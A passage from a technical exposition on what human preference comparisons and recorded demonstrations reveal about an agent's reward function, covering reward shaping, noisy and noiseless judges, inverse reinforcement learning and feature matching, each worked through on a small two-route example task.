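In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on judgements of this kind. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. They then trained a neural network to predict a reward for each step by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these judgements, with the sum of a clip's rewards as the clip's utility. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human judgement was enough for most of the standard tasks they tried.

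If two trajectories or fragments have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the judge prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\beta(G_1 - G_2))$. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons of full trajectories or fragments identify, with and without this noise in the judge's choices. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the inverse temperature $\beta$. The examples below use $\beta = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

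If no trajectory in the data can contain a certain step, the data don't constrain that step's reward. With full trajectories, this applies to every step that the agent cannot reach from a starting state. With fragments, which can begin in any state, it applies only to steps that are impossible in the environment.

### Full trajectories and their starting states

Suppose first that the observer learns the exact return of every trajectory. Potential shaping changes a full trajectory's return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the observer can't detect it if every starting state has a potential of zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer can detect any other change to the rewards of reachable steps.

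The proof constructs the potential. Take two rewards, $R$ and $R'$, that give every trajectory the same return, and a state $s$ that the agent can reach. All trajectories that reach $s$ by a particular path share an opening and differ only in how they continue. If $R'$ gives more than $R$ for the opening, it must give less for the continuation, and by the same amount for every continuation. Let $\Phi(s)$ be that amount, measured from $s$. Now take a step from $s$ to $s'$, a continuation $\xi'$ from $s'$, and the trajectory $\xi$ made up of the step followed by $\xi'$. Then

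$$R'(s,a,s') = G'(\xi) - \gamma G'(\xi') = \big[G(\xi) - \Phi(s)\big] - \gamma\big[G(\xi') - \Phi(s')\big] = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

which is the shaping formula. With the potential of 4 at Middle, for example, the extra 2 for *long* cancels the 4 taken from *finish* or *quit*, because the discount halves the later loss.

Noisy comparisons contain slightly less information. The observer can pick one trajectory as a reference and use the log-odds of each comparison with it to calculate every other return relative to the reference's return. The reference's return remains unknown, so the returns are known only up to an additive constant. The same proof shows that logit comparisons of full trajectories identify the reward up to shaping that gives every starting state the same potential $k$, where $k$ can be any constant.

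For the two-route task, this leaves two free numbers, $t$ and $k$:

$$r_{\text{short}} = 2 - k, \qquad r_{\text{long}} = t - k, \qquad r_{\text{finish}} = 6 - 2t, \qquad r_{\text{quit}} = -2t$$

The original reward has $t = k = 0$, the reward with a potential of 4 at Middle has $t = 2$ and $k = 0$, and the reward shaped with the optimal values has $t = k = 3$. Under all three, *long* then *finish* beats *short* with probability 0.731, and *short* beats *long* then *quit* with probability 0.881. Knowing the exact returns would rule out the third reward, because each of its returns is 3 lower than under the original.

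*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the same point in terms of the loss minimised when fitting a reward model. The loss exceeds its minimum by at least a positive constant times the variance of the error in the learned return across the trajectories in the data. An error of −3 on every trajectory has zero variance, so it does not raise the loss. If the model instead learns a reward of 10 for *finish*, the error is 2 on one trajectory and zero on the other two. When the three trajectories are sampled equally often, the variance is 8/9, and enough comparisons will reveal the mistake.

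When runs can begin in several states, comparisons can detect the potential unless it has the same value in all of those states. Suppose some runs of the two-route task begin at Middle. Under the original reward, finishing from Middle has a return of 6, so it is preferred to *long* then *finish* from Start with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$. With a potential of 4 at Middle and zero at Start, its return falls to 2 and the probability falls to 0.269. A potential of 4 in both states would lower all the returns by 4 and change no comparison.

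*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, in never-ending tasks, if two distributions of trajectories have different mixtures of starting states, some shaping function reverses the preference between them. Comparisons across starting states can therefore rule out shaping that does not affect optimal behaviour.

If people only compare trajectories that begin in the same state, their comparisons leave a separate additive constant undetermined for each starting state, as they do for each prompt in the language-model datasets.

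### What fragments add

Shaping has a larger effect on a fragment. When a fragment of $n$ steps runs from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the cancellation leaves a term at each end:

$$G'(\text{fragment}) = G(\text{fragment}) + \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term for the end state vanishes in a full trajectory but can remain in a fragment. Under the original reward, the single step *long* earns 0 and the single step *short* earns 2, so a judge prefers *long* with probability 0.119. With a potential of 4 at Middle, both steps earn 2 and the judge prefers *long* half the time. Comparing these two steps can therefore distinguish rewards that no comparison of full trajectories from Start could.

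Skalse and colleagues prove that logit comparisons of all possible fragments identify the reward of every possible step exactly. Their argument uses a fragment with no steps at all, which has a return of zero. If a step beats this empty fragment with probability $P$, its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A judge may find it odd to compare something with nothing, but comparing fragments of different lengths can provide the same information. For example, *long* then *finish* contains everything in *long* plus one discounted step. Under the original reward, it beats *long* alone with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, which implies a reward of $3/0.5 = 6$ for *finish*. This requires a known $\beta$, since otherwise the reward's scale is undetermined, as it is for single options.

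It also requires the judge to add up the rewards inside the fragment and ignore where the fragment leads. Someone who knows that *long* makes a later reward of 6 possible might well prefer it to *short*. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work on learning from comparisons assumes that judges consider only the rewards inside the fragment, although people may also consider its last state.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories when it simulates human feedback, because summed reward is a poor predictor of how people judge short segments. With a full trajectory, the judge doesn't have to guess what happens next, so it is more plausible that judgments follow summed reward. But these comparisons contain less information about individual steps, which makes it harder to learn which steps deserve credit. Identifying every step's reward exactly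 from short segments depends on the assumption that judges ignore what happens after the segment ends.

### Clips of equal length

Christiano and colleagues gave both clips in a pair the same number of steps, and this is still the usual practice. Equal lengths hide a change that comparisons of full trajectories can detect. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the return of each $n$-step fragment by

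$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1})$$

This amount is the same for both clips, so it cancels. With single steps and known $\beta$, the log-odds give the difference in reward between any two steps, so only the constant remains undetermined.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best if the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts, but not if every run lasts equally long or never ends. In the two-route task, subtracting 3 from every reward put *short* (−1) ahead of *long* then *finish* (−1.5). The table compares the resulting reward with the original and with the one shaped by a potential of 4 at Middle.

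| | Original reward | Potential of 4 at Middle | 3 subtracted from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the step *long* beats the step *short* | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| Probability that *long*, *finish* beats *short* | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| Best route | *long*, *finish* | *long*, *finish* | *short* |

Single-step comparisons reveal the shaping but not the shift. The reverse is true of full-trajectory comparisons, so neither source is more informative than the other. Full trajectories are safer for choosing a route, because the shaping they don't show has no effect on which route is best.

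*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a more common case. An agent in a grid earns −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest path. If the learned reward is 2 higher everywhere, each step earns +1 and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Both rewards fit comparisons of equally long segments equally well. In Knox and colleagues' own grid worlds, where runs could end at different times, the standard method performed catastrophically with both human and simulated judges until they added a correction.

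Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, noting that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined". This normalisation fixes the free constant, and in a task of variable length the choice of constant affects behaviour. The four rewards in the two-route task average 2. Subtracting that average gives 0, −2, 4 and −2, so *short* and *long* then *finish* both return 0. The agent would be indifferent between two routes that the original reward ranks. If *finish* appeared more often in the data, the mean would be higher and the agent would prefer *short*.

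Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often force every run of a task to last the same number of steps. Another solution is to let clips run past the end of the task. Steps in a terminal state earn zero by definition, so the constant doesn't change their reward. In the two-route task, *short* followed by one idle step is as long as *long* then *finish*, and comparing the two would reveal the shift. However, the learning program must hold the reward for the idle step at zero. If it adds the constant to idle steps too, the comparison no longer reveals the shift.

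Longer clips alone don't solve the problem. If every clip had to contain exactly two steps and stop when the task ended, only *long* then *finish* and *long* then *quit* would qualify. Comparing them determines only the difference between the rewards for *finish* and *quit*. Skalse and colleagues leave open the general effect of minimum and maximum clip lengths.

Single-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor, as Knox and colleagues point out. Each clip ends before any discounting begins, so its return is the same for every $\gamma$. Under the original rewards, the long route has a return of $6\gamma$ and beats *short* only if $\gamma$ is above one third. Someone who has learned the rewards from single steps must therefore get the discount factor from elsewhere to work out which route is best.

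### Judges who never make mistakes

Comparisons by a perfectly accurate judge show only which return is larger, not by how much, so perfect accuracy may not provide the best data. Christiano and colleagues used such a judge in some of their experiments, where a program replaced the human and always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

Suppose the reward for *finish* rises from 6 to 100. Before the change, the fragments of the two-route task ranked *finish* (6) first, then *long* then *finish* (3), then *short* (2), and then everything with a return of zero. The change raises the first two returns to 100 and 50 but leaves the order the same. However, the noisy judge would prefer *long* then *finish* to *short* 73.1 percent of the time before the change and almost always after it.

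Skalse and colleagues prove a lower and an upper limit on the ambiguity that remains after noiseless comparisons of fragments. The lower limit is the scale of the rewards, which comparisons can never identify because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the order of any fragments. The upper limit holds because comparisons of single steps show the order of their rewards, and comparisons with the empty fragment show which rewards are positive, negative or zero. Any change to the rewards that leaves every comparison the same must therefore preserve their order and keep every zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues call such a change a zero-preserving monotonic transformation.

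The environment determines where a task falls between these limits, and Skalse and colleagues give an example at each end. In the first, the agent has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second once. If a judge reports this tie, the ratio between the two rewards is fixed and only their scale is free. In the second example, the agent takes one step with a positive reward and then earns zero forever. Every fragment earns either that positive reward or zero, so comparisons are consistent with any positive value for the first step's reward.

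The two-route task lies in between. The fragments show that *long* and *quit* earn zero and that *short* earns a positive reward. They also show that *long* then *finish* beats *short*, so *finish* earns more than twice as much as *short*. Rewards of 2 for *short* and 3 for *finish* would keep the order of the single steps, but *long* then *finish* would not beat *short*.

Comparisons of single steps would not rule out those rewards, which make *short* the better route. Knox and colleagues construct a similar example for every fixed segment length. Noiseless judgements of fixed-length segments can therefore fail to identify the best behaviour, even in a deterministic environment.

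For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give only a lower limit on the ambiguity. Such comparisons can never detect shaping with the same potential in every starting state, or scaling by a positive constant. In some tasks they also miss other changes, such as raising *finish* to 100. Shaping and scaling can't produce this change, because they preserve the ratios between gaps in return. The gap between the two best routes was half the gap between *short* and *long* then *quit*, but after the change it is 24 times as large.

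For this small task we can write the exact class directly. It contains every reward that satisfies

$$r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{finish}} \;>\; r_{\text{short}} \;>\; r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quit}}$$

In other tasks the known limit is exact. If a never-ending task has one state and two actions, noiseless comparisons reveal only which action earns more. Any two rewards that agree on this differ only by an added constant (shaping) and a positive factor (scaling). A general description would have to cover both kinds of task, and Skalse and colleagues left finding one as an open problem in 2023. Later work has produced counterexamples and results for related kinds of data, but apparently no exact answer.

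### How mistakes reveal the size of a difference

The missing information matters when actions have uncertain results. In a deterministic task with one starting state, the trajectory at the top of the noiseless order is optimal, so the sizes of the gaps don't affect which route to take. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one with an equal chance of winning some amount and losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better, with an expected reward of 0.5. If the win is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. A perfect judge ranks the outcomes as win, safe, lose in both cases, so the ranking doesn't determine which action is better.

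A judge with logit noise would give different answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the judge prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73.1 percent of the time. It prefers a win of 11 to the safe outcome 75.0 percent of the time, but a win of 9 only 71.1 percent. The risk is worth taking exactly when the judge prefers the win to the safe outcome more often than it prefers the safe outcome to the loss. An observer can check this without knowing $\beta$, because the best action depends only on the ratio between the win and the loss.

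This benefit disappears in practice when the judge is nearly perfect. With $\beta = 1$, the judge would prefer the safe outcome to a win of 11 about twice in 100,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about 12 times. Unlimited data would still distinguish the two rewards, but few projects could collect enough comparisons to do so. Outcomes of intermediate value would help, since the judge makes more mistakes when the gaps are smaller, but the task may not have any.

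The argument also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Skalse and colleagues stress that an observer can infer the size of differences from logit noise because the observer knows exactly how mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. If a judge picked the worse option 10 percent of the time regardless of the gap, the observer could infer only the order, even with unlimited data.

Christiano and colleagues' model combines both kinds of error by adding a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious. The probability of preferring the better clip therefore never rises above 0.95, and when one clip is much better, random errors far outnumber the mistakes that reveal how much better it is. With $\beta = 1$, distinguishing a win worth 11 from a win worth 9 by two standard errors would take about twenty million comparisons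 of the win with the safe outcome.

### Comparing lotteries

An observer can also learn the size of differences in return from a perfectly consistent judge by having the judge compare pairs of lotteries over trajectories. The judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected return.

Suppose a judge can choose between *short* for certain and a lottery that gives *long* then *finish* with probability $p$ and *long* then *quit* otherwise. Under the original reward, the lottery is worth $3p$ and *short* is worth 2, so the judge is indifferent when $p$ is 2/3. If *finish* were worth 100, the judge would be indifferent at $p = 0.04$. The indifference point therefore distinguishes these two rewards, which noiseless comparisons of trajectories could not do.

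The general proof uses the same idea, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. The best and worst trajectories serve as reference points. For any other trajectory, there is one lottery between these two that the judge considers equally good. The probability of the best trajectory in that lottery gives the other trajectory's position on the scale from worst to best. Comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories therefore determine all returns up to a shared additive constant and positive factor. They identify the reward up to positive scaling and shaping with the same potential in every starting state. Logit comparisons of full trajectories with an unknown $\beta$ leave the same ambiguity.

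In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) considers the case in which both lotteries always begin in the same state. The potentials of different starting states then no longer have to match, so comparisons cannot identify any of the potential shaping or the scale of the reward function. Skalse also checks that a best and a worst trajectory exist even when there are infinitely many trajectories, because rewards in the distant future have almost no effect on the return.

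When a judge sees one randomly drawn trajectory from each of two policies, they compare two outcomes rather than two lotteries. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) shows that a judge who always prefers the higher return can then favour the worse policy most of the time. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The second has an expected return of 4 but loses 60 percent of the comparisons. In *Sign-SZPO*, the judge can instead compare the average returns of batches of trajectories. With ten runs from each policy, the second policy's average would be higher about 95 percent of the time. Larger batches bring the judgement closer to a comparison of expected returns, but someone has to watch all those runs and average their returns accurately.

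*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm given only the order of answers can always pick the language model that people like best overall. One candidate may be slightly better on nine prompts and much worse on a tenth, and order alone does not show whether the gains outweigh the loss. The logit model supplies the missing sizes by treating frequent disagreement as a sign of a small difference. But if one prompt is harder to judge than another, the extra noise will make differences between its answers look smaller than they are.

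### When the judge will not choose

Christiano and colleagues also let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They treated the first answer as a tie and discarded the second. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats a refusal to compare as evidence that objectives conflict. For example, one car drive may be faster and another safer, and the judge may have no settled way to trade speed against safety.

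In their model, each trajectory has a separate total for each objective. The probabilities of the four possible answers depend on the sum and the spread of the differences between the two trajectories' totals. Suppose drive A is 3 better than drive B on speed and 1 worse on safety. The sum is 2, which makes the judge more likely to prefer A. The two differences lie 2 above and 2 below their average of 1, and this spread makes the judge more likely to call the drives incomparable.

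If each objective is a weighted sum of known features and the compared pairs are varied enough, as Drago and colleagues assume, unlimited answers identify each trajectory's total over all objectives. They don't identify how much the objectives conflict, because the judge's sensitivity to conflict is also unknown. For example, differences of 2 and 0 on two objectives have the same sum as differences of 3 and −1 but half the spread, so they would produce the same answers from a judge twice as sensitive to conflict. This is another version of the trade-off between scale and temperature.

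Fixing the sensitivity by convention is enough to separate two objectives, though the data don't show which is which. With three or more, there are infinitely many ways to redistribute the totals among the objectives without changing any sum or spread. A policy that maximises the sum of the objectives is still optimal under all of them, but these answers can't identify a separate reward for safety, however many drives people compare.

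## Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally

An agent that always acts optimally shows which options are best, but not how the others compare with each other. A perfectly accurate judge could supply that information by ranking any two trajectories. Skalse and colleagues found recordings of optimal behaviour less informative than almost every other data source they ranked.

Russell (1998) proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a research problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to treat it formally, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They meant it to be used for finding out what a natural system such as a foraging bee is optimising, and for training a machine from an expert's example. Related work in control theory goes back to Kalman in 1964, according to lecture slides from McGill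 University (2024).

### The inequalities

Suppose the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy $\pi$, which takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$. The policy is optimal if no other action has a higher action value in any state:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Each inequality compares following the policy with deviating from it once and then returning to it. Longer deviations need no separate check, because if no single deviation helps, $V^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution.

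Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state. $R(s)$ then appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, so all that matters is where the actions lead. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, so $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. Substituting this gives the condition that Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

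$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The observer knows the coefficients of $R$, so this is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, with zero on the right-hand side. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions.

In the two-route task, rewards belong to actions, and the demonstrated policy is *long* and then *finish*. There is one inequality for each state:

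$$r_{\text{finish}} \ge r_{\text{quit}}, \qquad r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{finish}} \ge r_{\text{short}}$$

If the other three rewards keep their original values, any reward of at least 4 for *finish* satisfies both. Rewards of 6 and 100 fit equally well, although 100 makes finishing almost seventeen times as valuable to the agent.

A reward of zero for every step also fits, because it turns both inequalities into $0 \ge 0$. The same is true in every environment and for every policy, so the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of the problem.

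### What the missing actions show

The zero reward fits because the inequalities allow ties. If the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, as Skalse and colleagues assume, then any action it never takes must be worse than those it does take, so each "at least" becomes "more than". The table shows both versions for an agent that always goes *long* and then chooses *finish*.

| Rewards for *short*, *long*, *finish*, *quit* | Fits if the agent may neglect some optimal actions | Fits if the agent takes every optimal action |
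|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 6, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 0, 100, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 3, 0, −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |

The third row describes an agent that gets reward from the journey but none from arriving. The fourth describes one that likes to keep going, so it prefers *long* to *short* but is indifferent between *finish* and *quit*. The stricter assumption rules out the fourth and fifth rows, but it still allows rewards that are almost zero everywhere, such as the original rewards divided by a million.

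Seeing a tie is much more informative. If *short* gave a reward of 3, both routes would return 3 and the agent would sometimes take each. The observer could then infer that $r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{finish}} = r_{\text{short}}$. Anyone who already knew the rewards for *short* and *long* could work out that *finish* is worth exactly 6, whereas a preference for one route would give only an upper or lower bound. Exact ties are rare, however. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that there is generically a single best action.

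The assumption can also mislead, because a commuter who likes the train and the car equally but takes the train out of habit would appear to prefer it. Skalse and colleagues also have to assume that how the agent chooses among equally good actions depends only on which actions are tied. Otherwise, an agent could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it picks one of them.

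### Optimality-preserving transformations

Under these assumptions, Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy identifies the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. To construct one, choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, with zero for terminal states. These numbers will be the new optimal values. Then set the average reward for each action to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big] = \Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Psi(s')\big] - d(s,a)$$

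where the shortfall $d(s,a)$ is zero if the action was optimal under the old reward and any positive number if it was not.

The reward plus the discounted value of the next state then equals $\Psi(s)$ for optimal actions and is less than $\Psi(s)$ for all others. This makes $\Psi$ the optimal value function for the new reward, so the same actions are optimal as before. Conversely, any reward with the same optimal actions has this form, where $\Psi$ is its optimal value function and $d$ is its negated advantage function. The formula constrains the reward only on average over next states, so it also allows successor redistribution.

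In the two-route task, let the new values of Start and Middle be $v_0$ and $v_1$, and let the shortfalls of *short* and *quit* be $p$ and $q$:

$$r_{\text{short}} = v_0 - p, \quad r_{\text{long}} = v_0 - 0.5\,v_1, \quad r_{\text{finish}} = v_1, \quad r_{\text{quit}} = v_1 - q$$

The original rewards have $v_0 = 3$, $v_1 = 6$, $p = 1$ and $q = 6$. Raising *finish* to 100 changes these to $v_0 = 50$, $v_1 = 100$, $p = 48$ and $q = 100$. Logit comparisons of full trajectories would determine $p$ and $q$ exactly, leaving only $v_0$ and $v_1$ free. The optimal policy shows only that $p$ and $q$ are positive, so there are still four unknown numbers, as many as there are rewards.

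### States the demonstrator never visits

Skalse and colleagues extend their result to recordings, which show the policy only in the states the agent visits. A reward function consistent with the recordings must make exactly the demonstrated actions optimal in those states, but it may make any set of actions optimal in the others.

Suppose *short* gives a reward of 5, so the agent always takes it and never reaches Middle. The recordings then show only that

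$$r_{\text{short}} \;>\; r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,\max(r_{\text{finish}},\, r_{\text{quit}})$$

Either action could be the better one at Middle, and either could be terrible. But the rewards there can't be so high that the agent would no longer choose *short*. If *short* is worth 5 and *long* is worth 0, both *finish* and *quit* must be worth less than 10. With *short* still worth 5, *finish* can be worth 1,000 only if *long* is worth less than −495. The rewards of states that the agent could never reach have no such limit.

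Watching a skilled driver who never skids gives evidence that skidding is worth avoiding, but it doesn't show how to steer out of a skid.

### Choosing one reward from the set

An algorithm has to return a single reward, so Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Their method finds the reward that maximises the gap between the action value of the demonstrated action and that of the next best one, summed over all states. Doubling every reward doubles this sum, so the method must also limit the size of the rewards. Slides from Brown University (2024) add a penalty $\lambda$ on the total absolute reward, which favours sparse rewards (ones that are zero almost everywhere). The whole problem is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

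In the two-route task, the sum of the gaps is

$$r_{\text{long}} + 1.5\,r_{\text{finish}} - r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{quit}}$$

If each reward must lie between −10 and 10, the same demonstrations lead to different rewards depending on $\lambda$. With no penalty, or with any $\lambda$ below 1, the best choice is 10 for the agent's actions, *long* and *finish*, and −10 for the alternatives, *short* and *quit*. If $\lambda$ is between 1 and 1.5, *finish* gets 10 and the other three rewards are zero. Above 1.5, every reward is zero, which is the degenerate solution again.

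The sum of the gaps is $p + q$, so it does not depend on $v_0$ or $v_1$. Only the size limit and the penalty determine whether the reward comes from setting out or from arriving. Maximising $p + q$ also assumes that the agent's choices were clear-cut, but a narrow preference for *long* over *short* would have produced the same recordings.

A preference for sparse rewards may be reasonable. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that the maximum-margin answer is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which amounts to assuming that rewards are sparse before seeing any data. That assumption holds in some tasks, such as the simulated grids on which Abbeel and Ng tested their method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Each grid had 64 regions, and each region had a 90 percent chance of having no reward. But the support for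 a sparse answer there comes from knowing how the grids were made, which watching an agent cross one would not reveal.

In a later version, Ratliff and colleagues (2006) required a larger margin for policies that differ more from the expert's. Rawat and Rust also relate an objection by Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods require the demonstration to earn more reward than every alternative under one reward function, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. However, a demonstrator's mistakes can also show how much worse the other actions are.

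### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng aimed to perform as well as the expert rather than to recover the true reward. Their motivating example was motorway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane and many other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the right weights for these factors.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided with another. For any policy, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of expected discounted totals of the features. If $w$ is the list of weights, the policy's expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. A policy whose totals match the expert's therefore earns the same return, whatever the weights are. If the match is only approximate, the difference in return is

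$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. With weights of length at most 1, totals within a distance of 0.1 of the expert's guarantee a return within 0.1.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies tried, and looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. The number of demonstrations that guarantees success depends on the number of features, not the number of states. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares each round's "reward function" to a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from that of the policies tried so far.

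The two-route task shows that the final weights can bear little resemblance to the true reward. Each of the four actions has its own feature, so the weights are the rewards. The expert's feature totals are 1 for *long*, 0.5 for *finish* and 0 for the other two actions. With either starting policy in the table, the algorithm finds the expert's route after one round and stops.

| | Original reward | Learned, starting from *short* | Learned, starting from *long*, *quit* |
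|---|---|---|---|
| *short* | 2 | −0.67 | 0 |
| *long* | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| *finish* | 6 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| *quit* | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Best route | *long*, *finish* | *long*, *finish* | *long*, *finish* |
| Best route if *finish* is unavailable | *short* | *long*, *quit* | *short* |

Both runs reproduce the expert perfectly. They disagree about whether the agent values setting out, and the only reason is the arbitrary starting policy.

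For imitation, this may not matter. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching features, not on finding the expert's reward. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, later gave another algorithm that guarantees near-expert performance. Skalse and Abate agree that the preferences an imitator infers need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help it imitate. They add that the inferred preferences must be faithful when the aim is to understand what someone wants.

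The reply is sound for a machine that will do the same task in the same environment, provided the features cover what the expert cares about. But it is hard to reconcile with Abbeel and Ng's reason for learning a reward, which is that reinforcement learning treats the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". As the last row of the table shows, when *finish* becomes unavailable, an agent maximizing one of the two learned rewards takes the long route for no benefit. Observers would have had to watch the expert in the altered task to know which reward to trust.

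## Demonstrations by an agent that acts with noise

At Middle in the two-route task, an optimal agent always chooses *finish*, however small the lead of *finish* over *quit*. If the agent's choices follow the logit model instead, it quits about once in 400 visits when the lead is 6 and about once in 21 when the lead is 3. The frequency of its mistakes therefore shows the size of the difference, as it does with a noisy judge.

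Unlike a judge, who compares whole trajectories, an agent chooses one action at a time. Each choice depends on both the reward for that step and the value of the next state, and the observer sees only their combined effect.

### Hidden tastes or deliberate randomness

Economists describe such agents with dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust developed one in 1987, in a study of when to replace bus engines, by extending McFadden's random utility model to repeated decisions. As Rawat and Rust explain, a model without noise cannot account for people who choose differently in the same recorded state. Rust's model gives each action a random term that the agent sees before choosing but the observer never sees. The agent takes the best action given the current terms, and plans ahead knowing that the terms will be different at the next decision.

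Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the same model in machine learning papers from 2008 and 2010. They began with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which usually leaves many policies to choose from. They picked the most random policy that matches the expert's feature totals, because it adds no pattern that the data do not require. This yields one weight per feature, and these weights also maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions. The method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of a set of Pittsburgh taxi routes kept out of the training data.

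The 2008 version measured the randomness of whole trajectories, including randomness from the environment, so the modelled agent was too willing to take risks in tasks with random outcomes. The 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, measures only the randomness in the agent's choices.

If Rust's random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, both lines of work arrive at the entropy-regularised agent. With an inverse temperature of 1, three equations describe it:

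$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The first equation is the logit formula with action values in place of utilities, and the third is the Bellman equation. The second makes a state worth slightly more than its best action. For example, if *quit* also gave a reward of 6, Middle would be worth $6 + \log 2 = 6.69$. The extra 0.69 is, for Rust's agent, the benefit of having two good options when either may turn out to suit it better when it chooses, and for Ziebart's agent, a bonus for acting randomly.

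Rawat and Rust doubt that the second reading describes people, who have no clear reason to care how random their own policy is. We can't tell from recordings which reading is correct, because the two agents behave identically.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used a third model, in which the action probabilities follow the logit formula but the action values are those of optimal behaviour. This agent, usually called Boltzmann-rational, makes mistakes now but plans as if it will make none later. It behaves almost identically to the entropy-regularised agent in the original two-route task, where both choose *long* with probability 0.731 and *finish* with probability 0.9975. If *quit* also gave 6, the entropy-regularised agent would choose *long* with probability 0.794, while the Boltzmann-rational agent would still choose it with probability 0.731.

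### From choice probabilities to rewards

An observer who knows the policy can work backwards to the reward in two steps. The first is to take logarithms of the action probabilities. $V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi(a'\mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that an analyst can recover these differences under other known noise distributions too. With Gumbel noise, taking logs is all it needs. In the two-route task, the difference is 1.001 at Start and 6 at Middle. (The first figure is slightly above 1 because the choice at Middle adds a little to the value of *long*.)

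The second step uses the Bellman equation to remove the value of the future. Since $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s)$, the average reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')\big] = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

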